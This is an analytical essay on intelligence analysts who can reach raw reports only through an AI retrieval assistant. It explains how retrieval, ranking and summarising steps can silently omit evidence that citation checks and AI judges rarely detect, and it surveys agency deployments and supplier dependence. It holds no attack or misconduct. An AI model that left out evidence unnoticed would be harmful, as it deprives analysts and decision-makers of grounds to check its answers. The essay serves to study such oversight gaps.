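# When an AI assistant is the analyst's only route to raw evidence

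## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be the only route to the evidence?

Intelligence analysts judge, from incomplete and often secret information, what is happening in the world and what may happen next, so that a government can act. They spend much of their time finding and reading reports. Some can now ask an AI assistant instead, a system built on a language model that searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Intelligence services are adopting AI quickly, and the CIA reported testing roughly 300 AI projects in one year, according to the trade-press article *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*.

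An AI assistant is the only route to the evidence when analysts can, in practice, reach the underlying reports only by asking it. They never read the reports it fails to show them, and they have no independent way to learn that those reports exist.

### From collection to the analyst

The US government's public outline, *How the IC Works*, divides the work of its 18 intelligence organisations into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. For example, an agency might intercept and record a phone call whose subject policymakers have made a priority. The recording is raw intelligence, which means nobody has yet thoroughly examined or evaluated it. Processing staff decode it, translate it and prepare it for computer storage and retrieval. An analyst then considers it alongside satellite images, an agent's report and the local press, and writes finished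 intelligence, an assessment for decision-makers.

The analyst already depends on other people's choices. A translator picked one word over another, and somebody wrote the subject line. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service because they cannot sit in a foreign cabinet meeting themselves. An assistant that searches for the analyst adds another layer of delegation.

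Until now, analysts have had several routes to reporting at once. One is the daily queue, known as "traffic". In a public CIA profile, a cyber threat analyst describes spending most mornings reading intelligence reporting and updating assessments. *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019), a chapter from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, also lists running standing search queries, sifting reports by title or subject heading, talking with colleagues ("Did you see that report from the embassy?") and meeting the people who collect human or signals intelligence. Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted communications and other emissions.

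Each of these methods misses some material. The National Academies point out that choosing reports by title fails when the originator has described the contents badly, and a keyword search misses a report that uses a different word. But what gets missed varies with the method and the reader. Hundreds of other officials see much of what an analyst sees, so someone else may read a report that one reader skips. The National Academies call it rare for one analyst to be the only person who reads a report, though only a few colleagues may see the most sensitive material.

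By 2020, analysts were receiving far more traffic than they could process, according to *The Analytic Edge*, a brief by Brian Katz for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute. The brief describes analysts working across multiple queues, unconnected shared drives and spreadsheets they kept by hand, and proposes AI tools to rank, recommend and summarise the traffic. An analyst who never opens the 900th report in a queue misses it just as surely as one whose assistant fails to retrieve it. The case for assistants is therefore strong, and the problem arises only when they replace every other way to reach the evidence.

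### How an assistant answers

Most assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves documents matching the user's query, adds them to the prompt (the text the language model receives) and asks the model to answer from them. In an intelligence service, the analyst types a question, the system searches an index of the reports and retrieves a small selection, and the model writes a few paragraphs with citations. More elaborate assistants run several searches, using early results to shape later searches. In either design, the model reads only what the search returns, and the analyst reads only what the model writes and cites, so a relevant report can drop out at several points.

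### Optional, default, sole route

While the assistant is optional, analysts still read their queues and run their own searches, so they may well find a report it misses in the morning's traffic. Once the assistant becomes the default, analysts ask it first and usually stop there, but they can still use the older tools if they doubt its answer. When the assistant is the only route, an analyst who doubts its answer has no other way to check the evidence.

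An AI assistant is the only route to the evidence, rather than the default one, when analysts cannot in practice reach the evidence without it, even if policy documents provide for another way. One test would be to switch the assistant off for a day and ask an analyst to find the reporting on a current question. If the analyst can still do the job but takes longer, the assistant was only the default, whereas an analyst who cannot begin had no other route.

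An AI assistant can go from being the default route to the evidence to being the only one without anyone deciding that it should, most plainly when a search tool is retired. On August 11, 2025, Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs, which let other companies' software query its search engine directly. It encouraged customers to move to a product in which AI agents draw on Bing while generating their answers. Those customers could switch to another search provider, and anyone could still open Bing in a browser, but an analyst on a classified network has no other provider. If the office that runs the network retires a search page to save money because few people use it, the assistant becomes the analyst's only route to the evidence.

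Tighter permissions can also make the assistant the only route to the evidence. *ICD 504*, a US intelligence directive on managing data, requires agencies to list all their data in a common catalogue but already lets them record data exempt from discovery in a separate inventory. Suppose a security office, worried about leaks, lets the assistant read a sensitive store and lets analysts see only the assistant's answers. That is a reasonable measure against leaks, but it leaves analysts unable to browse the store themselves.

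Staff cuts remove the other routes to the evidence more slowly. An analyst can find an overlooked report by calling the officer who ran the source, but only if the officer still has a job and time to answer. Keyword search also depends on people writing accurate subject lines, so it becomes less reliable when they leave, even though the search tool is still available.

Relying on an AI assistant can also erode analysts' skills. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) sets out a future for the profession from inside the CIA's digital directorate, from which Grunspan has since retired. In its first phase, officers move from collecting and processing data by hand to overseeing AI systems and verifying their outputs. In the wider scheme, AI systems manage the flow of information between teams. Verification guards against false statements, but to check that an answer is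 complete, an officer has to search the collection some other way. Officers who no longer handle the data lose practice at such searches.

The formal rules might not reflect an analyst's dependence on the assistant. A US policy statement, *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, gives authorised staff a "responsibility to discover" information that could help their mission, and a further responsibility to request it. The duty presumes that staff can search for themselves. If direct search falls out of use, the duty remains in force, and staff fulfil it by asking the assistant.

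### Omission and fabrication

Public worry about language models has centred on fabrication, in which a model states something that no source supports. Citations are a good remedy, because the analyst can open the cited report and check whether it contains the claim. Fabrication also seems to be becoming less common, at least in some settings. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that hallucinations were rare when four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered structured questions about 24 cancer papers. However, the models received each paper in full, so the result does not show whether they would have found the right papers themselves.

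An omission is a relevant item in the collection that the assistant does not show. Checking the assistant's citations won't reveal an omission, because every citation can be sound. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that an omission "leaves no text to point at". They tested this on notes of medical consultations by planting one error in each note, either removing a fact or adding or altering one. They then asked AI judges to score the flawed note and the version without the error against the transcript. A judge that guesses would score the flawed note lower half the time. Across eight designs, the judges scored it lower 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered content, and 50% to 63% of the time for omissions.

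Other tests have also found that AI reviewers catch false content more readily than omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checking flawed chains of reasoning identified 95.6% of hallucinations and 28.4% of omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that a small open model caught 71% of the wrong entries added to an answer key and 10% of the valid entries removed from it. That sevenfold gap comes from the study's weakest reviewing set-up. The ratio was different for a frontier model that could see all the candidate entries, but omissions were still harder to catch once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

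People may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But to notice an omission, a reader needs something to compare the answer with. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers about scholarly papers, and all ten found incomplete ones. The study records a worry that readers who had not read a paper closely would not know that the system had ignored an important part of it.

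Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy. Judges did better when they first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, although even the more sensitive of the two methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. This check depends on having the complete transcript. An analyst who can reach the evidence only through an assistant has the equivalent of the note but not the transcript, and so can't make it.

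### Nineteen unseen reports

Recall and precision, two measures from the study of search engines, make the problem exact. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993) gives the standard definitions, in which recall is the percentage of relevant documents that a search retrieves and precision is the percentage of retrieved documents that are relevant.

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 reports, and 50 of them bear on an analyst's question. The assistant's answer cites 31 reports, all of them genuine and relevant.

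- Precision = 31 ÷ 31 = 100%
- Recall = 31 ÷ 50 = 62%
- Relevant reports that the analyst never sees = 50 − 31 = 19

The analyst can work out the precision in an afternoon by reading the 31 reports. Calculating the recall also requires the total number of relevant reports, 50, which the analyst has not been given. Counting them by hand would mean going through the entire collection, which at two minutes a report would take about 3,300 hours, or some 83 working weeks. An answer with 62% recall looks like one with 98% recall, since both are fluent, well cited and correct in everything they include.

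An assistant with 62% recall may still do better than an analyst with a keyword search and a deadline, who might have found 25 of the 50. How much the misses matter depends on what is in the 19 items the assistant missed and whether anyone can still come across them.

### From a missed report to a bad decision

Most missed reports do no harm. One leads to disaster only if analysts depend on the assistant, the assistant leaves out something important without their noticing, it leaves out the same thing for everyone else who asks, and a decision-maker takes an irreversible action based on the result.

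For an AI assistant to be the only route to the evidence, everyone who might have raised the alarm has to depend on it. If one colleague still reads the raw traffic, that person could report what the assistant left out.

The omission matters only if the 19 missed reports contain something that the other 31 lack. Often they won't, because intelligence reports tend to repeat each other. If the assistant's misses are random and only one of the 50 reports contains the crucial fact, there is a 38% chance that the analyst never sees it. That chance falls to 14% if two reports contain the fact, and to 5% if three do. But assuming that misses are random is optimistic. If the three reports come from one agent and use the same unfamiliar cover name, an assistant that misses one will tend to miss the others too, and the risk rises back towards 38%.

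Colleagues are less likely to catch a missed report the more alike their searches are. If ten analysts search independently and each misses 38% of what is relevant, all ten will miss a given relevant report about once in 16,000 times. If all ten ask one assistant with one index, and it fails each of them in the same way, the chance that they all miss the report stays at 38%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several apparently separate checks. Actual use would fall between these cases, since analysts word their questions differently and hold different clearances. But a supervisor who checks a draft by asking the same assistant whether anything is missing adds much less protection than one would expect from a second reviewer.

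Finally, the missing material must be enough to change the decision, and the decision must become irreversible before that material surfaces. A government can amend a sanctions list next week, but it can't undo a missile strike. According to the National Academies, much analytic work supports immediate decisions by presidents, commanders and police. Even a reversible decision will be corrected only if someone discovers that it was wrong, and if next week's review goes through the same assistant, the 19 reports may still be missing from it.

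## How far have intelligence services moved towards this?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that any intelligence agency has removed its analysts' direct access to raw intelligence. But several US agencies already use AI, or plan to, for the first sift of what they collect, and humans may never see some satellite images.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Most of what outsiders know comes from speeches in which officials describe new tools but seldom mention which old ones remain. An agency that retired a search page would have little reason to announce it.

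### What the agencies have described

The CIA has given the fullest account. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The agency's AI projects, about 300 in all, covered work such as data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The total is therefore little guide to how analysts now find reports.

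The CIA's plans would affect analysts' access to evidence more directly. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The coworkers would help draft key judgements, edit text, compare drafts with professional standards, and sort material so that analysts can review trends in it. The sorting would have the most direct effect on which reports an analyst sees. Ellis also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. That would probably put officers further from the evidence, since the agents would do much of the searching and report back.

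The CIA already has a chatbot that answers analysts' questions about open-source intelligence, which comes from published and commercially available material. The chatbot is part of the agency's OSIRIS platform, which also uses language models to summarise the material, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The Aspen Institute (2024) described OSIRIS as broadly shared among US agencies.

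The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects SIGINT, seems to be at an earlier stage. In September 2026 David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it triage far more data. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that he expected analysts to use AI soon to evaluate scattered pieces of information, which can now take days or weeks.

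The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and other data about places, has gone furthest in public. Its Maven system uses computer vision to detect and label objects in images and video. Like the assistants discussed here, it selects what people look at, but it doesn't answer questions in prose. It had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). The NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, also said he wanted to ask questions about places and get answers that combine text and images, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. Such a system would be much closer to those assistants.

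Some of the NGA's output already reaches readers without human involvement. Whitworth said in June 2025 that such products were circulating at the highest levels of government under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). That was ten months before Ellis announced the CIA's first AI-generated report. The label shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product, as Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* explains, but not whether the machine failed to detect something.

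Much less is public about the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military. Its director, Lieutenant General James Adams, wants to organise data so that machines can take over many of the analysts' rote tasks, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. Semafor's only detail about Britain is that its foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024.

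### Where the deployments fall on the scale

The table below places each deployment only roughly, because the public descriptions give little detail. A single new fact about which search tools remain available could change any of the placements.

| Deployment | Stage | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| CIA's OSIRIS chatbot | In use | Optional, since analysts can find much of the material elsewhere |
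| CIA's AI coworkers | Planned | Optional at first; the default if analysts begin their work there |
| NSA's AI triage | Under development | The default, if analysts start from what the AI ranks highest |
| NGA's Maven | In use | The default for known sites; close to a sole route for searches of large areas |
| DIA and MI6 tools | Few public details | Unknown |

Maven has two positions because analysts look at images for different reasons. Suppose one analyst monitors a known airfield and another searches a desert for a mobile missile launcher. If Maven stopped working, the first could still open yesterday's image of the airfield, but the second would have thousands of images and no good way to choose which to open first.

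If Maven misses the launcher, the image stays in the archive, where anyone with the right clearance can open it. A tip from an agent or an intercept might still lead an analyst to it, but without one the analyst has no reason to look, and the right of access is of little practical use.

### What pushes agencies towards a sole route

The amount of data is the most obvious pressure. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* warns that geospatial data could triple over five to ten years. If it does, and the number of analysts and their working speed stay the same, the share they can examine will fall by two-thirds, for example from 30% to 10%. William Adkins, the second-ranking official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said "we don't have enough humans to go through all this".

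No agency can solve this by asking people to look at everything. But as people look at a smaller share of the material, fewer of them come across things the software missed, and the agency has fewer chances to learn how often the software misses something.

Agencies also want to move faster. Whitworth said Maven had substantially shortened the work of choosing targets, and nobody with only minutes to spare will repeat a search by hand. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an industry audience in June 2026 that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). That approach is sensible for a tool whose failures people notice, but if an assistant leaves out a report and nobody notices, the agency won't know there is anything to correct.

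Changes in staffing and training may add to the pressure. Novelly (2026) reports in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* that the NGA is making AI and data management a core part of its jobs. The agency's priorities in 2025 also included building trust in AI among its staff, according to Albon (2025) in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*. Good training could teach analysts where a tool fails, but analysts who keep finding its citations accurate may assume that its answers are complete.

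Rules about access could have the largest effect, because they can close a route to the evidence entirely. Ratcliffe described a "data sprint" to standardise the CIA's data and bring its holdings together. This could help analysts who search for themselves as much as it helps an assistant, since separate stores and different formats make searching harder for both. It would also make it easier to route all access through a single gateway. The outcome depends on whether the agency keeps a direct search tool for the combined collection.

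Grunspan and colleagues come closest to proposing such a gateway. Their plan includes a "need-to-know communication model", in which AI systems would pass insights to the people who need them most. An analyst left off a distribution list today can ask to join it, but if software decides item by item who needs what, the analyst may never learn that there was anything to ask for. The plan doesn't call for ending direct search, however, and its first phase includes platforms that keep data "searchable and accessible".

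### The argument within the profession

Grunspan and colleagues argue that the intelligence cycle, the sequence of steps from collection to dissemination, can't last because it was not designed for so much data or such urgent questions. They warn that services that keep to it may fall behind their adversaries. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, also fears that US intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. To prevent this, Schlickenmaier proposes investments and policy changes across six forms of "software-defined intelligence".

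In the second phase of the plan by Grunspan and colleagues, AI would combine several sources and "synthesize new data to fill gaps". But a gap can be useful evidence. If a normally busy source produces nothing for a month, an analyst may ask whether it has gone quiet or its reports have been lost. If the software filled that month with estimates and didn't clearly mark them, the analyst might never think to ask.

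Some practitioners outside government want to replace the intelligence cycle altogether. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief by a team that builds AI-based intelligence programmes, describes software that sorts and flags incoming material. The analyst accepts each item, challenges it or adds context. The system records where the item came from, what brought it to the analyst's attention and what the analyst decided. Later the team can score its judgements against events and trace a bad one to the step that failed.

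Such records would improve on a finished report that shows little of the reasoning behind it. They would help less with a raw report that the software never flagged, because no analyst would have accepted or challenged it. Unless the system also logs what it set aside, a reviewer investigating a wrong forecast will find only the reasoning about the items the software flagged. The team acknowledges that its approach does not yet have a long track record.

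The opposing worry is that a language model helps shape the analyst's reasoning. A colleague who suggests how to frame a problem influences a few conversations, but a model can do this for every analyst many times a day, and may draw them all towards the most conventional interpretation. Busy analysts may accept the result uncritically, and junior ones may spend less time in the discussions with mentors that develop judgement. This worry rests more on theories of how people think together than on measurements inside intelligence offices. If it is right, an assistant can cause analysts to miss reports both by failing to find them and by steering analysts away from the questions that would have led to them.

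Officials answer such worries by promising that people will stay in charge. Ellis said humans would keep making the important decisions, and Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow". The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said a model could not replace an analyst's creative thinking, GovCIO Media reports. These promises are about who makes the judgement, but an analyst with complete authority over it could still have seen only 31 of the 50 relevant reports.

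### Dependence on one supplier

An agency can also lose its assistant altogether. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered the removal of products made by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

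Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. According to the court's opinion, as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused the department's terms on February 26, and on March 3 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared its product a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove it. President Trump also told all federal agencies to phase out the company's tools.

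The courts have split because the department used two separate legal designations. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That order left the department free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to do so (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

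The case doesn't establish that any analyst depended on Claude to find reports. It does give a realistic idea of how much notice an agency might get. Ratcliffe said that the CIA used to take as long as 24 months on average to buy a technology for the whole agency, and at least nine more to assess its security. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Suppose an agency starts looking for a replacement on the day it receives a 180-day removal order:

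- At the old pace, it waits 24 + 9 = 33 months and spends about 27 of them without an assistant.
- At the new pace, the replacement arrives at about the time the old assistant leaves, provided that the six months include the security assessment.

During a gap like that, analysts with no other route could not reach the reports, but everyone would at least know that the assistant was gone. Its replacement could be harder to judge, because it may miss different reports than the old model did, and analysts would have no obvious way to tell.

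The CIA wants to avoid depending on one supplier. Ellis, who did not single out Anthropic, said that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and that it was looking to use several vendors. The NSA also wants access to a wide range of models. Having several suppliers would protect an agency well against the loss of one, but less well against omissions if all their models search the same index.

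Suppose the index leaves out 10% of the relevant reports, and each of three models independently misses 30% of those it includes.

- Recall with one model = 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%
- Combined recall with three models = 0.9 × (1 − 0.3³) ≈ 88%

Adding more models would bring the combined figure closer to 90% but never above it, because no model can retrieve a report that the index lacks. The gain from combining models would be smaller if they tended to miss the same reports, as similar models probably would. If an agency has contracts with three suppliers but its analysts put each question to only one model, their recall is still 63%.

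## At which steps can an assistant lose a relevant report?

An assistant can only show reports that are in its index. Even then, the search can miss a relevant report, the cut-off can exclude it, the second sorting can rank it too low, and the language model can misread it or leave it out of the answer. Each step loses some reports, and later steps can't recover them unless the assistant searches again.

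Suppose an analyst asks whether a missile brigade is preparing to leave its base. One of the 50 relevant reports is a two-page account from an agent who works at a haulage firm. The agent writes on the first page that the drivers call the missile launchers "the furniture", and on the second that the furniture will move on Thursday night.

### Getting the report into the index

Ingestion turns incoming material into text that the assistant can search. If the agent wrote on paper, software has to recognise the letters in a scan, and if the agent wrote in another language, a person or a program has to translate the report. Errors in either step can hide the report. A bad scan may turn "launchers" into "launch ers", which a keyword search won't match. A translator who doesn't know the drivers' slang may write "household goods", and then even an analyst who knows the slang word won't find the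 report by searching for it.

Language models also struggle with words broken up by stray spaces, but more spaces don't always make them do worse. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside the words of contracts, code changes and maths problems, ranging from none to one between every pair of letters. They then asked models to compare two versions of each document and list the lines that differed. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku generally did worst at moderate damage, which is typical of scanning, and partly recovered when every letter stood alone. The researchers suspect that the models can process text as words or as letters but do neither well in between. On an easier test, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku solved single maths problems almost perfectly at every level of damage, so a poor scan may do little harm once the model has the right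 short report.

Access rules can also remove a report. If the analyst has no clearance for the agent's reporting, the assistant should skip the report, but its answer might not say so. If the assistant has no permission to read the store, it loses the report for every analyst, even those with clearance.

The system then splits each report into passages, because the models that prepare text for searching take in only a limited amount at once. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes search experiments in which documents were cut off after 300 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model. Splitting keeps the end of a long report searchable, but it can separate sentences that make sense only together. Here the explanation of the slang goes into one passage and Thursday night into another, which on its own seems to be about moving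 furniture. Designers can let passages overlap or attach a summary of the whole report to each one, but this helps only if the overlap or summary includes the explanation.

### Searching by similarity

Many assistants search by meaning, either alongside word matching or instead of it. A model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that act as coordinates, so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. The encoder also turns the question into a vector, and the system returns the passages nearest to it. A search about missiles can therefore return a report that mentions only rockets.

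But one vector has to represent everything in a passage. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out that a high similarity score can reflect the general subject but not a detail in one small part. If the agent spent most of the second page complaining about wages, that page's vector would be close to those of reports about wages.

There is also a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search that must be able to return any possible set of k documents out of n, with a clear gap in score between those k and the rest. They proved that each vector then needs at least d numbers, where

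d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents, and 2γ is the gap in score. The proof works by counting question vectors. Any two sets each contain a document that the other lacks, so those two documents must rank in opposite orders for the two sets' questions. The two question vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit in d dimensions.

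For 50 relevant reports out of 100,000 and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 179 numbers per vector. The encoders that Weller and colleagues tested use 1,024 to 4,096, so the limit alone would not make them fail. For sets of 1,000 reports, the minimum rises to 2,334, which is more than most web-scale search systems use. Real systems also need more than the minimum. For pairs drawn from 100 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 4, but the researchers needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test.

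Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents listing what various people like, and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Encoders that use one vector per document struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results, while an ordinary keyword search got nearly all of them.

It now seems that the mathematical limit explains little of this failure. Wikum and colleagues took 20 collections of documents, including LIMIT, and calculated that in nearly all of them a search could find more than 95% of the relevant documents if every question had the best possible vector. With the vectors encoders actually gave the questions, the search rarely found half, under a strict measure that let it return only as many documents as were relevant. Training on similar questions did not fix this. On LIMIT,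 one large encoder learned its training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new ones. Wikum and colleagues accept that another training method might work better. If they are right about the cause, though, an agency would gain little from buying longer vectors and more from improving how its system handles questions.

One improvement is to store many vectors per passage, typically one for each token, and match each word of the question separately. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) gives a mathematical case for this method, and on LIMIT a model of this type found 99.8% of the correct documents for new questions after training. The method requires more storage and makes scoring slower, according to *NeoMME* (2026).

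The method helps much less with the furniture report, because LIMIT's questions and documents share their key words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a small version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the keyword search lost more than 89% of its score and a leading encoder lost 38.9%. Wikum and colleagues also used BRIGHT, a set of hard questions whose relevant documents often share few words with them. For new questions in BRIGHT, the trained many-vector model found on average about 18% of the relevant documents, compared with 25% for the best single-vector model and about 9% for an untrained keyword search.

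### The cut-off and the re-ranker

The search ranks every passage but passes on only the top results. If it passes on 20 passages and 50 reports are relevant, recall can't exceed 40%, however good the ranking. It will often be lower, since several of the 20 may come from one report. A cut-off that suits a narrow question, such as the name of the brigade's commander, can therefore do badly on a broad one. A person using an ordinary search engine can turn to the second page of results, but an assistant looks further only if its designers built it to.

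Many systems have the first search return a longer list, then re-sort it with a re-ranker, a model that reads the question and the candidate passages together. Re-ranking can be far more accurate than comparing vectors. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 questions from the small version of LIMIT, and it answered every question correctly. The best encoder got fewer than 60% of the correct documents into its top two.

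A re-ranker is too slow to process all 100,000 reports, so it scores only the passages that the first search returns. If the furniture passage ranks 140th and the list stops at 100, the re-ranker never scores it. Lengthening the list to 200 would be an easy fix in this case, but it would also add more irrelevant passages for the re-ranker to sort, and there is usually a second cut-off after re-ranking.

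### Reading a long context

The context is all the text a language model receives at once, which here means the analyst's question, some instructions and the chosen passages. Leading models can now take in about a million tokens, but the search is still necessary because 100,000 reports of 500 tokens each would come to 50 million.

Models used to become noticeably worse at using their context as it grew. Chroma's *Context Rot* reported this for 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, even on simple tasks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and all of them were less accurate with 128,000.

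The best models have become much better at finding a stated fact. On a demanding test that hides eight items in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). Simon Willison notes on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 96.3%. If the furniture report reaches a model this good, and the analyst asks directly when the furniture will move, the length of the context should rarely cause the model to miss the answer.

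Questions that require combining many reports remain harder. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 texts of 512,000 tokens. The models recalled facts almost perfectly, but when they had to follow a long series of changes, such as balls moving between cups, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. The researchers told them not to use code, which an intelligence assistant might be free to use. Even so, an analyst who asks where the brigade's launchers are now, after 60 reports of movements, is asking the same kind of question, and a model that misses one movement could give the wrong location even though it had all 60 reports. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 also did well on simple tasks and much worse as the tasks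 became harder.

A report's position in the context can also matter. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised model called Jev were all least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle, in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that fact-checking tended to get worse as the context grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, even though the context contained the evidence. An agency that runs a smaller or older model on a classified network shouldn't assume that the model reads as well as GPT-6 Astra.

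### Choosing what to write

Any summary leaves out most of its source. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with clinicians' summaries. The summaries directly included 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. An assistant that condenses dozens of reports into four paragraphs has to be similarly selective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as trained to include only the context that matters. Most readers will welcome that, but deciding what matters is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job.

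Models don't agree with each other on importance either. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same medical details, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.66 with written grading rules, though that was between a different pair of models. An agency could therefore get more consistent summaries by writing down what its assistant must always include, such as any date for a military movement.

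In medicine, omissions now seem to outnumber fabrications. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 fabrications. The gap was smaller in an earlier study of emergency-department summaries by GPT-4, where 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had fabrications. Lin and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. Their software proposed ten possible omissions for each summary, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The average would be lower if it included only omissions that both clinicians confirmed, but the summaries may also have had omissions that the software didn't propose.

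People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

Lin and colleagues' software learned what to look for from clinicians' past summaries. An intelligence agency could try the same with its archive of finished assessments and the raw reports behind them. But software trained this way would learn what analysts found important in the past, and might rate the first report of something new too low.

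An assistant that checks its own draft for gaps may still miss an omitted report. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could identify missing text. The researchers gave each model a complete poem, number sequence or set of code changes, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on a combined measure of recall and precision. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tried scored between 86% and nearly 100%.

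Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, because a missing line leaves nothing to relate to. In support, they found that a visible marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. Newer models may well do better. Tong and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 improved on the same task when it reasoned at length first. However, the benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had 2025 models at the top of its table in June 2026.

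The effect of the markers suggests that it could help to number the reports the system gives the model and require the model to account for every number, including those of reports it did not use. Each unused report would then have a visible entry. This would not help with reports that were lost before they reached the model.

If a report is missing, the analyst might not notice, because the assistant might fill the gap with unsupported claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only part of what they had to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced that to zero. An agency can easily add such a sentence.

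### How the losses multiply

The steps fall into four stages, and overall recall is the product of their rates:

Overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

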